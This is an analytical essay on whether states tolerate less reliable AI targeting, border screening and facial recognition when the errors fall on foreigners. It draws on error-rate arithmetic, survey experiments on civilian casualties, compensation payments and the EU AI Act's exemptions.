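# Do states accept lower AI reliability when the errors fall on foreigners?

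## How does a state decide how many AI errors are acceptable?

Armed forces use AI decision-support systems, which recommend fighters and military sites as targets for a person to approve. Border agencies use AI to check identities and to choose which travellers and migrants to examine more closely. Police forces use it to find suspects, most visibly by matching faces on camera against a list of wanted people. All of these systems make mistakes. They can mistake a farmer for a fighter, or lead officers to turn back a student at the airport or stop a shopper in the street.

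The three uses differ in who bears the errors. Targeting systems nearly always assess foreigners, meaning people who are not citizens of the state using the system, whether they live inside its territory or abroad. Immigration systems also screen mostly foreigners, while domestic policing affects mainly citizens. If states demand less of AI when foreigners bear the errors, standards should be loosest in targeting, strictest in policing, and somewhere in between at the border. Testing this requires defining "standard" carefully, because an AI system has no single error rate and a state can loosen its standard in several places.

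### Why "99% accurate" says little

A system that searches for members of a group can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a person or object wrongly flagged, such as a civilian marked as a fighter. A false negative is one the system should have flagged but didn't. How many of each occur depends on the base rate, the share of the screened population that belongs to that group.

Suppose an AI system screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 are real targets, a base rate of 0.1%. If it detects 90% of the real targets and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else, it flags 900 people correctly and 9,990 wrongly. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%.

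The seller of this system could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate. *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (Sublime, 2024) defines accuracy as the number of correct classifications divided by the number of all classifications, and the system correctly leaves 989,010 people alone. Software that never flagged anybody would be 99.9% accurate. The system's poor precision depends on the base rate as well as the software. If the base rate rose to 10% and the detection and false positive rates stayed the same, the system would produce 90,000 correct flags and 9,000 wrong ones, a precision of 91%. An agency that tests a system on a group with many real targets should therefore expect much lower precision when it uses the system on a whole city.

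Even people who warn about this problem can make mistakes with it. Sublime simulated crime-prediction software in London, Beijing, Hyderabad and New York, and estimated that a system with 95% precision and 95% recall (the detection rate) would wrongly flag between 4,800 and 9,600 Londoners. The simulation also set accuracy at 95%, which implies 480,000 misclassified Londoners. These figures cannot all be correct. If one Londoner in a hundred is a criminal, 95% precision and recall would produce only about 9,600 errors, counting both wrong flags and missed criminals, and accuracy would be 99.9%. If instead the software wrongly flags 5% of innocent Londoners, it wrongly flags about 475,000 people. High precision is very hard to achieve at a low base rate, and a high score on another measure does not show that a system has it.

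The choice of denominator for the error rate matters just as much. In 2019 researchers from the University of Essex evaluated six trials of live facial recognition by London's Metropolitan Police. Thompson (2019) reported in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that only eight of 42 matches were correct, an error rate of 81%. The police put the error rate of the same trials at 0.1%. Both calculations are correct, but the researchers divided the wrong matches by all matches, while the police, according to an explanation that Verdict published, divided them by everyone whose face the cameras had scanned. Errors per person scanned matter to someone who wants to know how likely the system is to flag them wrongly. Errors per match matter to an officer deciding whether to stop someone the system has flagged, and to a commander deciding whether to strike. If a state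 publishes errors per person scanned for one use and errors per match for another, the public cannot compare the two.

### Where to set the threshold

Most of these systems produce a score or probability rather than a yes or no, so someone has to choose the decision threshold, the value above which the state acts on the result. Lowering the threshold catches more of the people sought but also wrongly flags more other people.

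*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, has unusually clear figures on this trade-off. The laboratory tested the software British police use to search custody photographs. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a database of about 180,000 images and 3,914 for people who were not.

| Face-match threshold | Searches for people not in the database that returned a false match | People in the database found |
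|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |

Lowering the setting by the last step, from 0.75 to 0.70, finds three more people in every thousand and raises the false positive rate by almost 20 percentage points. The *Summary* (2025) of the test by the Home Office, the British interior ministry, reports that at the setting police use, the software returns the true match in over 99% of searches where there is one to find. On these test images, a true match rate over 99% is compatible with a false positive rate of either 3% or 33%.

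Nothing in the table settles which row is right. For that one needs to know how bad each kind of error is. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave the standard rule: choose whichever prediction has the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that the person in question really is a target, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting on the flag has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, since the action is a mistake with probability 1 − p. Leaving the person alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper course when

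(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) presents Elkan's rule in this form. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false positive is nine times as bad as a false negative, the threshold is 0.9, so the state should act only when it is at least 90% sure.

The threshold can also fall well below one half. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) gives the example of a bank that reasonably blocks a large card payment that is most likely legitimate, because letting a fraud through would cost much more than annoying a customer. So a state that acts on flags that are probably wrong is not necessarily reckless. It depends on what the action does to the person, and a second look at a passport does far less harm than a missile.

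The formula needs calibrated probabilities to be applied literally, as *To do or not to do* (2021) points out, but many models produce scores that only rank cases from less to more likely. If a model is calibrated, nine in ten of the cases it scores at 0.9 turn out to be real. A face-match score of 0.9 does not guarantee this, and the National Physical Laboratory warns that thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable. Two agencies that both "require 0.8" may therefore have very different standards.

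In practice, officials weigh missed identifications against false alarms informally. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes how the force settled on a threshold of 55 for its street cameras. The scientific adviser to British police chiefs told the force that it could go down to 51, but that 1.7% more identifications were not necessarily worth 0.23% more false alarms. The small rise in false alarms matters because so few passers-by are on the watchlist. Suppose 100,000 people walk past, 100 of them are on the watchlist, and both figures are percentage-point increases in the usual rates. The lower threshold would then find about two more wanted people and raise about 230 more false alarms.

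Other British police made the opposite choice about the custody-photograph software. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, found that police chiefs raised its threshold in 2024 to reduce racial and other bias, then reversed the decision a month later. Forces had complained of fewer leads after the share of searches that produced a possible match dropped from 56% to 14%. The state knowingly accepted more false positives at home, so the victims' nationality does not explain every low threshold.

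### Adding a discount for foreigners

So far C_FP has stood for the harm of a wrong flag, whoever suffers it. Now let the state count harm to a foreigner at only a fraction of the same harm to a citizen. Call the fraction w, the discount weight, a number from 0 to 1. When the wrongly flagged person is a foreigner and the missed target would have harmed citizens, the threshold becomes

w × C_FP / (w × C_FP + C_FN).

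If a wrong flag counts as nine times as harmful as a missed case and the state applies no discount (w = 1), the threshold is 0.90. With w = 0.1, it falls to 0.9/1.9, or 0.47, so the state tolerates up to a 53% chance that a flag is wrong, compared with 10% before. These limits apply to the most doubtful case on which the state still acts. The average flag will be more reliable because some cases clear the threshold easily.

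The weight w describes how a state behaves, even if the state never writes it down, and governments sometimes behave as if it were very low. Dana (2010), in *Valuing Foreign Lives and Settlements*, observed that American cost-benefit analysis has traditionally left out gains and losses to people living outside the United States, which in effect gives them a weight of zero. Rowell and Wexler (2014), in *Valuing Foreign Lives*, proposed as a default that governments should spend on protecting foreign lives according to what their own citizens would be willing to pay for it, so that w would follow from citizens' preferences. Both works concern public policy in general, and how much weight voters and governments actually give to foreigners is a separate empirical question.

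Two features of the formula deserve attention. The first is that the discount works only because the two errors fall on different people. If the missed target would also have harmed foreigners, as when an army screens a crowd to protect the foreign town it occupies, w multiplies both costs and cancels out. The threshold is back at 0.90, however little the state cares about anyone involved. (It might of course not bother to screen at all.)

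The second makes a discount harder to detect from the outside. If w stays at 1 and a missed target becomes ten times as costly, the costs are 9 and 10, and the threshold is 9/19, again 0.47. A state that values foreigners at a tenth therefore uses the same threshold as a state that values everyone equally but treats a miss as ten times as costly. War raises the cost of a miss, and most of the people the system puts at risk in war are foreign. This is one reason why comparing military and police error rates cannot by itself settle the question, and the higher cost of a miss is only one of several rival explanations for a difference between them.

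### Whether to use the system at all

Before a state chooses a threshold for individual flags, it decides how well the system must perform to be used at all. This is the deployment threshold, and the same weight also lowers it.

If the state acts on all 10,890 flags in the earlier example of a million people, it prevents 900 misses, each worth 1, for a gain of 900. It also takes 9,990 wrongful actions, each counted as a harm of 9, for a loss of 89,910. No state that counted everyone equally would use the system. At w = 0.1 the loss falls to 8,991, still far more than the gain. At w = 0.01 it falls to 899, just below the gain, even though the software is no more accurate.

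In general, ignoring running costs, a system of this kind is worth using when its precision exceeds w × C_FP / (w × C_FP + C_FN). This is the same formula as the decision threshold, applied to the average flag. The table shows the highest false positive rate that a state could accept under this formula in the worked example, with costs of 9 and 1.

| Discount weight w | Probability needed before acting | Tolerated chance that the flag is wrong | Highest acceptable false positive rate |
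|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 18% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 53% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 92% | 1 in 100 |

Thresholds used in real deployments rarely come with a calculation. For live facial recognition in England and Wales, the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) sets a benchmark that, in most scenarios, false alerts should be 0.1% or less of the people who pass the camera. Within that benchmark, the senior officer responsible decides what level is acceptable for the force's purpose. The benchmark is stricter than the 1% in the worked example, but it still allows many of the alerts officers receive to be wrong. In a crowd of 100,000 with 100 wanted people, a system that finds 90 of them and just meets the benchmark also raises about 100 false alerts, so slightly more than half of its alerts are wrong.

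### Accepting more error without choosing a number

A state can accept more mistakes without changing any threshold, most simply by cutting human review. Suppose reviewers check the 10,890 flags, reject nine in ten of the wrong ones and keep all the right ones. That leaves 900 correct flags and 999 wrong ones, which raises precision from 8% to 47%. If the state removes the reviewers, or gives them so little time that they approve everything, precision falls back to 8%, but the software's measured error rate stays the same. The Home Office relies heavily on human review in defending its custody-photograph searches. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigator checks again, and nobody is supposed to act on the match alone. A fair comparison between uses therefore has to include human review as well as the software.

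A state can also leave the error rate unmeasured. Measuring it requires ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge of whether each flag was right, and someone has to collect that. Sometimes this is easy. To estimate the detection rate of facial recognition cameras, the College of Policing recommends putting police staff on a special watchlist and counting how often the cameras recognise them as they walk past. It is harder for a targeting system in use, because finding out whether a dead man was a fighter takes an investigation, often in territory that the attacking state does not control. A state that puts little weight on harm to foreigners also has less reason to pay for that investigation, so a low standard of reliability and missing data can have the same cause. They can also have separate causes, and the two cases look the same to an outside observer.

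The United States has recently moved towards deploying AI before establishing its reliability. In January the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's current name, told its commanders that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Its memorandum lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, creates a board that can waive non-statutory requirements, and sets no maximum error rate. *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* (Lopez) reports a speech in which Secretary of War Pete Hegseth described such barriers, including testing, as operational risks. The department's testing office acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* (Department of Defense) that methods for assessing these systems are still emerging. This is good evidence that the department is willing to trade reliability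 for speed, but poor evidence about foreigners in particular, since the memorandum gives competition with adversaries as its reason and covers office software as well as weapons.

Public bodies are careless about their own populations too. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued that policymakers and scholars habitually assume that deployed AI works and focus on other concerns. One of their examples is a facial recognition pilot by New York's transit authority, which went ahead despite a reported error rate of 100%.

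### What would count as evidence

A higher error rate among foreigners would not by itself show that a state accepts lower reliability for them. An equally strict system will produce more wrong flags for each correct one where real targets are rarer. Error rates can also differ between groups at the same threshold. At a setting of 0.80, the National Physical Laboratory measured false positive rates of 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. If a country's foreign residents come disproportionately from groups that the software handles badly, they will suffer more errors even if the rules make no distinction by nationality. That is unjust, and a state that leaves it in place is making a choice, but that choice is different from setting a lower standard for foreigners.

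Testing the claim requires comparing how a state treats citizens and foreigners under the same system or for the same purpose. It would support the claim if an agency acted on weaker matches for foreigners than for citizens at the same checkpoint, tested a tool before using it on citizens but not before using it on migrants, or gave foreigners' cases less human review. The evidence would be stronger if the gap remained when missing a target was equally harmful in both groups and it was equally easy to check whether the system was right. Equal treatment under those conditions would count against the claim, as would a laxer standard for citizens.

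At least one written standard fits the claim poorly. The European Union's Entry/Exit System registers the fingerprints and faces of short-stay visitors from outside the Union, so almost everyone it checks is a foreigner. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) sets the system's accuracy requirements at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the same rate as the British police benchmark. At that rate, the system must miss fewer than 1.5% of registered travellers when it searches by fingerprint. The decision also requires accuracy to be measured at least monthly. The test involves removing a traveller's own record from the database, running the search anyway, and counting any match as a false positive. The two benchmarks come from different authorities and cover different tasks, so they are not directly comparable, and the requirement does not guarantee that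 the system performs this well at the border. Still, the decision sets a numerical error limit for a system used on foreigners and requires checks against it, which is more than the Department of War's memorandum provides for anyone.

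## Do voters and governments count harm to foreigners for less?

A state could give less weight to harm to foreigners for two reasons. Its voters may care less about foreigners than about one another. Or they may care, but mistakes abroad lead to so few lost votes, lawsuits or expenses for the government that officials can ignore them. Researchers have studied the first possibility mostly through wars fought with ordinary weapons, which is useful here because people's attitudes toward machines don't affect their answers.

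### Trading soldiers for civilians

The best-known experiment is in Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In July 2015, a representative sample of Americans read a mock news story, which The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017) describes in detail. In the story, Iran has attacked an American aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 people, and the United States has invaded, but the invasion has stalled after 10,000 American deaths. The president can march on Tehran and lose 20,000 soldiers, or deliberately bomb civilians in the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrendering. Depending on the version, the strike is conventional and kills 100,000 Iranians, or nuclear and kills either 100,000 or 2 million.

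*Not Just a War Theory*, summarised on the website OpenGlobalRights, reports related experiments from August 2014 that used smaller numbers. In the scenario, American commanders have found a Taliban chemical weapons laboratory in an Afghan village. They can shell it, killing 200 civilians, or send soldiers from house to house, which spares the civilians but leads to between 5 and 50 American deaths.

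Each of these choices implies a weight on foreign lives. Suppose a respondent cares only about how many people die, and counts a foreign civilian as some fraction w of an American soldier. Killing 100,000 Iranians to save 20,000 soldiers makes sense only if w is below 20,000 / 100,000, or 0.2. With 2 million Iranians, w has to be below 0.01.

| Foreign civilians killed | American soldiers saved | Choosing the strike implies a weight below | Share who preferred the strike |
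|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (artillery) | 50 | 0.25 | nearly 75% |
| 100,000 (conventional) | 20,000 | 0.2 | 67% |
| 100,000 (nuclear) | 20,000 | 0.2 | 55.6% |
| 200 (artillery) | 5 | 0.025 | 49.5% |
| 2 million (nuclear) | 20,000 | 0.01 | 47.7% |

Taken literally, their answers imply that about half of these Americans valued a foreign civilian at less than a fortieth of an American soldier. In the earlier worked example, where a wrong flag does nine times the harm of a miss, a state that gave harm to foreigners a weight of 0.025 would act on flags that were only 18% likely to be right.

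Two results are good reasons not to take the figures literally. Raising the number of Iranian dead from 100,000 to 2 million cut the share of respondents who preferred the nuclear strike by only eight percentage points. Either hardly anyone gives Iranian lives a weight between 0.01 and 0.2, or many respondents had made up their minds about bombing a city and paid little attention to the numbers. In a separate question, about 59% said they would approve if the president ordered the nuclear strike anyway, at either death toll.

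The experiments also don't isolate the effect of nationality. The Americans at risk are soldiers, the foreigners are civilians, and no version puts American civilians in the city. The foreigners also live in an enemy country. According to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017), a large majority of those who favoured the nuclear strike said that the Iranian people bore some responsibility because they had not overthrown their government. In another of the Afghan experiments, all the villagers were Afghans, but respondents were significantly more willing to accept 500 civilian deaths when the villagers supported the Taliban than when they opposed it. At least part of the discount therefore depends on which side the victims support.

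Nationality also seems to matter. *Inconstant Care* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2023) studied the choice between protecting soldiers and sparing foreign civilians in the United States, Britain and Israel. Respondents who were more nationalistic, or who thought soldiers had not consented to risk their lives, were more willing to shift the danger onto the civilians. Israelis protected their own forces more often than Americans or Britons did. The same team's *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), which added France and asked about nuclear strikes, found that the British were consistently the least willing to target civilians. Dill and colleagues attribute part of the variation between individuals to a preference for compatriots.

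### Would people really choose this?

The main critics of the Iran experiment object that it gave respondents only two options. Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, repeated it and also let people answer in their own words. Most then rejected both options and proposed negotiation, withdrawal or air attacks on military targets, according to UMass Amherst's *Americans Would Oppose War Crimes in a War with Iran*. Over 80% agreed that civilians should never be the object of attack. Asking respondents to think about law and ethics beforehand made them much less likely to approve the strike. The surveys may also do some harm, since people who had already considered the Iran story were much more likely to say that bombing civilians was legal.

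This objection is serious if the experiment is used to forecast what Americans would support in a real war. It is weaker if the experiment is used to measure relative value, since someone who refuses to choose between two groups reveals nothing about how they weigh one against the other. But an official choosing a decision threshold also has other options, such as collecting more intelligence or paying for another reviewer, and the forced choice is little evidence of whether voters would want those options.

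Other research shows that most people give some weight to harm to foreigners. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) showed 1,046 Americans military strikes that varied at random in expected civilian deaths, effectiveness and weapon type. Expected deaths influenced support the most. Johns and Davies likewise found that foreign civilian casualties reliably but moderately lowered support for using force, and that humanising descriptions of the victims made little difference.

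Evidence from the real war with Iran in 2026 is similarly mixed. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say the Iran War Is Bad for the United States* found that 57% thought American leaders had not done enough to limit Iranian civilian casualties, while 38% thought they had. The Pew Research Center (2026), which surveyed 3,507 adults in March, found the public closely divided on much the same question. The outcome that worried its respondents most was higher gas prices. In a later Council poll, *7 in 10 Americans Say Iran War Not Worth Fighting*, 60% called it unacceptable to compensate Tehran for damage to civilian infrastructure. But that would mean paying an enemy government, and people might answer differently about compensating a bereaved family.

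Polls about surveillance are more relevant to border screening and policing than the evidence above. *Americans' Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden* (Pew Research Center, 2015) found that 54% of Americans thought it acceptable for their government to monitor the communications of other countries' citizens, while 57% thought it unacceptable to monitor those of American citizens. The sample was only 475 adults, and the question was about monitoring in general and did not mention mistakes. Still, unlike the bombing experiments, the poll compares citizens and foreigners under the same practice, and the gap it shows is real but much smaller than a factor of forty.

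### Experiments on AI weapons

Researchers who study public opinion on AI weapons have varied nearly everything except the nationality of the people harmed. In the most useful experiment for this question, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, 999 Americans read in June 2022 about a United Nations-mandated operation against Boko Haram insurgents in a Nigerian village. The commander could send a drone with a remote human pilot or an autonomous one that selected its own target. With no information about errors, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone. Telling respondents that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents doubled the odds of choosing it. Telling them that the piloted drone was somewhat more error-prone raised the odds another tenfold, so that roughly 60% chose the autonomous one. Making the autonomous drone's accuracy advantage even larger added little.

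So Americans do respond to error rates when the potential victims are Nigerian, though they may partly have been thinking of the mission, since a drone that hits the wrong people also fails to hit its target. In a separate survey, 300 Americans guessed that the piloted drone would misidentify its target 37% of the time and the autonomous one 55% of the time. These high figures don't show what error rates people would tolerate, because the respondents had to pick one of the two drones and could not call off the strike. No version placed the village in the United States, so the results don't show whether Americans would respond differently if the potential victims were American.

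Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues extended this work to Brazil, Germany and China in *Mind over Metal*. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about targeting errors shifted opinion similarly in all four countries, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. This is mild evidence against the idea that people stop caring about accuracy when they dislike the enemy enough, but it concerns the enemy's identity, not the civilians'.

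The largest survey contains even less evidence about errors. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI that differed in lethality and human control. In every country, support was lowest for fully autonomous lethal force. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they regard that use as a strategic necessity. If so, persuading voters that AI is dangerous would not necessarily make them demand a higher standard from their own army.

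No study seems to have measured the discount weight w for AI directly. PsyPost describes six studies in Israel and the United States in which most participants read about a planned strike on a military headquarters in a populated area and stated the maximum number of casualties they would accept. A researcher could easily adapt this design by having an AI system choose the target, asking for the highest acceptable chance of a mistake, and randomly varying whether the people nearby were citizens, allied civilians or enemy civilians. Until someone does this, any value of w for AI has to be extrapolated from research on soldiers and bombing.

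### What a mistake costs the government

A government can act as if w were low even when its voters' survey answers imply a higher value. Its choice depends on whether it ever faces consequences for an error.

Public opinion most obviously influences governments through votes. Experiments that Allison and colleagues review suggest that politicians change their views when they see polling, and that public resistance makes military officers warier of recommending force. But leaders act on what they believe the public thinks, and they can be wrong. Between 2001 and 2014, British leaders came to think that voters would not tolerate military casualties, which changed how British forces fought in Afghanistan. *The Specter of the Casualty* (Shindler 2026) concludes that they had misread the public. Foreign victims are at a further disadvantage because they and most of their relatives cannot vote.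 They depend on citizens to punish the government on their behalf, and those citizens will also be weighing other issues, such as gas prices, at the next election.

Voters can punish a mistake only if they hear about it, usually from a journalist. In 2021 Azmat Khan of The New York Times published an investigation of more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties from air strikes in the Middle East. Pentagon investigators had visited the site in only one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in only two. The Pentagon afterwards adopted new measures to reduce and investigate civilian harm, according to Inkstick's *Deep Dive*. Publicity can therefore put pressure on a government to reduce errors abroad. The effect may not last, since in 2025 the Pentagon moved to close the offices responsible for the new measures.

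By contrast, police in England and Wales must refer any death that follows contact with them to an independent watchdog. The Pentagon often had no troops near the places it bombed, but that explains the lack of site visits better than the lack of interviews, since Khan found many of the survivors.

Courts offer very little to foreigners hurt abroad, although the law distinguishes mainly by where the harm happened. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the American government for the negligence of its employees, excludes claims that arise in a foreign country and claims that arise from combat in wartime. Neither exclusion mentions nationality, so an American injured by a federal agency in Yemen cannot sue under the Act, though a Yemeni injured by one in Ohio can. In 2014 a federal court dismissed a suit over drone strikes in Yemen that had killed three American citizens, and in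 2017 an appeals court rejected a drone suit from the relatives of Yemenis. This is evidence against a discount based on nationality alone, but nearly everyone the rule leaves without a remedy is a foreigner.

Governments can pay far less for harm to foreigners than for harm to their own residents. After American aircraft hit a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military offered $6,000 for each person killed. Louisville paid 2,000 times as much, $12 million, to the family of Breonna Taylor, whom police shot dead in her home in 2020. Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 for a wrongful arrest based on a false facial recognition match, which is 50 times the amount offered for each death in Kunduz.

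Those ratios are poor measures of how much governments discount harm to foreigners. Compensation usually reflects lost earnings, and average income in the United States was about a hundred times that in Afghanistan. Adjusting for this shrinks the gap between Louisville and Kunduz from a factor of 2,000 to about 20. Louisville was also settling a lawsuit it might have lost, whereas armies make condolence payments voluntarily and without admitting liability. Famous American cases also settle for far more than ordinary ones, many of which bring the victim nothing.

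The charity Action on Armed Violence found that Britain's Ministry of Defence paid about £688,000 for 289 deaths in Afghanistan between 2006 and 2013, or roughly £2,400 each. In 2005 police in London shot Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician whom they had mistaken for a suicide bomber. His family reportedly received a little over £100,000, about forty times the Afghan average. He was also a foreigner, but he died in London, where his family could go to court and the press could follow the case for years. In 2015 an American drone strike accidentally killed Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian aid worker. His family had an allied government behind them, and the American government paid them more than €1 million.

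For an official choosing a threshold, the chance of having to pay matters as much as the amount. Khan found fewer than a dozen condolence payments in the Pentagon's files, which is less than one for every hundred reports. At the Kunduz rate, the expected payment for a reported incident with one death would be less than $60. Many of the reports may have been false, but only one led to a site visit, so it is hard to know how many. Such a small sum gives an army almost no financial reason to buy a more accurate targeting system.

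Retaliation is the only way foreigners can punish an attacking state without help from its voters or judges. Lyall, Imai and Blair (2011), in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, ran a survey experiment in Afghanistan and found that harm by the international coalition reduced support for the coalition and increased support for the Taliban. Harm by the Taliban did not produce a matching gain for the coalition. Interviews with 87 Afghan victims of coalition attacks, in *Distinction, Necessity, and Proportionality* (2019), showed that moral principles, not just the fact of being hurt, shaped how victims judged the harm done to them.

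In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal restricted air strikes on Afghan homes because he believed that civilian deaths were losing the war. An army that needs villagers' cooperation has reason to avoid false positives even if neither its commanders nor voters at home care about the villagers. A state that strikes from a distance and never has to govern the place it hits has much less reason to avoid such errors.

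## Do written rules on AI protect foreigners less?

Few rules on government AI mention nationality. Most sort AI by purpose, such as policing, migration control or defence, and foreigners lose protection when a rule exempts an activity that mostly affects them. An exemption for border agencies alone would be good evidence that a state accepts a lower standard for foreigners, but one that also covers the police is much weaker evidence, because the police deal mainly with citizens.

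### Borders and police under the EU AI Act

In principle, the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, holds software that assesses asylum seekers to the same standard as software that assesses criminal suspects. The Act classes many police and migration systems as high-risk, which subjects them to duties such as testing, documentation and human oversight. It sets no maximum error rate for either kind of system. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions for use.

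Any difference must therefore come from the exceptions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the main duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 but did not change the following exceptions.

| Provision | Effect | Does it also reach citizens? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(3) | The Act does not apply to purely military, defence or national security uses | Yes, for example in domestic counter-terrorism |
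| Article 2(1)(g) | Affected persons count only if they are in the Union | Yes, if they live abroad |
| Article 14(5) | Lawmakers can waive a check by two people | Yes, in policing |
| Recital 19 | Border control is not a "publicly accessible space" | Yes, when they cross the border, and in prisons |
| Article 49(4) | Authorities register their systems in a non-public database | Yes, in policing |
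| Article 111(1) | Large EU databases have until 31 December 2030 to comply | Partly, since some of the databases include citizens |

The check by two people applies to remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. This could be a valuable safeguard. In the earlier example of a million people, one round of review raised precision to 47%. A second, equally good and independent reviewer would raise it to 90%, with 900 correct flags and about 100 wrong ones left. (Real reviewers tend to be fooled by the same faces, so the gain would be smaller.)

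Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text of the provision, EU or national law can waive this check for "law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum" where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The waiver is as available to police as to border guards. If a country waived the check at the border but kept it for the police, that would be evidence of a lower standard for foreigners, but the Act does not require countries to do this.

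The rules on secrecy are similar. Public authorities normally have to register their high-risk systems in a public database. According to the European Commission's *Article 49*, police, migration, asylum and border authorities instead use a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. They also submit less information, and Statewatch's *Information to be registered in the EU database of high-risk AI systems* marks the details they can leave out. A Dutch citizen who checks the public database to find out whether the local police score people for risk will therefore learn no more than a Syrian asylum seeker would.

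The origin of this exemption is also evidence against foreignness as the explanation. Statewatch's *Automating Authority*, a critical report from a civil liberties group, quotes an internal document about the European Clearing Board, an informal group set up by senior police officers. According to the document, the board's lobbying led to "important changes" in the position of EU governments, including exceptions to the mandatory publication of police AI systems. If the document is right, police forces wanted secrecy for their own work, most of which concerns residents of their own countries.

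The delay for large databases still leaves foreigners some protection. It covers the Entry/Exit System, the Visa Information System, the fingerprint database for asylum seekers and a register of foreigners' criminal records, among others. The Act's outright bans already apply to these databases, and the Entry/Exit System has its own numerical accuracy requirements under the Commission's 2019 decision. Statewatch's description of the delay as a "total exemption" until 2030 is therefore too strong.

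Other public authorities also have until 2 August 2030 to bring their existing high-risk systems into line under the EU AI Act's *Article 111*, only five months less than the databases. The July amendment narrowed the databases' advantage by relaxing the rules for everybody else. Under the original Act, a database component launched in early 2027 had until the end of 2030, while a police system launched on the same day had to comply immediately. Now the police system has until August 2030.

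### Where the Act does leave migrants with less

The clearest gap for migrants concerns profiling. The Act bans software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality traits. Statewatch notes that the ban does not cover immigration, asylum or border control, so an agency may still use a traveller's profile alone to predict that they will overstay a visa. Protect Not Surveil, a coalition of campaign groups, tried and failed to extend the ban to migration.

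Even this gap may exist because lawmakers cared more about the distinction between criminal and administrative matters than the one between citizens and foreigners. The ban covers only criminal offences, so it also leaves out software that predicts which citizens will cheat on their welfare benefits. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the use of personal data by EU institutions, has criticised the omission of administrative offences in general. But almost everyone who faces immigration control is a foreigner, and lawmakers rejected a specific proposal to protect them.

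The EU AI Act bans the police from using live facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in certain serious crimes. *Recital 19*, which guides the interpretation of the ban, lists airports among these spaces but excludes "prisons or border control". The police would therefore need an exception to run a live camera in an airport's departure hall, but not to run the same camera at passport control.

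Returning citizens also pass that second camera. Migrants are still likely to be more exposed, because the ban covers only law enforcement. A border agency that uses live facial recognition to enforce immigration rules is outside the ban wherever it puts the camera. The Act therefore permits the practice at the border, but the agency would still have to meet the duties for high-risk systems, including testing, once they apply.

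People who apply from abroad face a different restriction. The EU AI Act's *Article 2* applies the Act to, among others, "affected persons that are located in the Union". The test is location, so it covers a Moroccan student in Lyon but not a French citizen in Rabat. In practice, though, most people outside the Union whom EU authorities screen are foreigners applying for visas or travel permits. Statewatch argues that the Act's protection of individuals therefore "stops at the EU's borders", and gives the example of the right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a harmful decision.

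Statewatch is right about the explanation, but its general claim goes too far. The same article applies the Act to any authority established in the Union that uses an AI system. When a French ministry uses high-risk software to assess a visa application from Rabat, the software will have to meet the same accuracy and oversight requirements as if the applicant lived in Lyon. The applicant does lose a way to discover and challenge an error, though Statewatch acknowledges that data protection law or the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights may provide another.

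### Military AI and the EU

The exclusion of military AI is a much larger gap than any of these. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Act therefore sets no rules for military software that recommends bombing targets, though it has detailed rules for software that ranks job applications.

The EU AI Act's exclusion of military AI does not mention the nationality of victims. Lawmakers justified it in *Recital 24* on the grounds that defence policy belongs largely to the member states and that public international law is the better framework for military AI. This is a reasonable argument for separate rules, but a poor one for having no specific reliability standard, unless international law supplies one. Existing treaties contain no error limits for AI.

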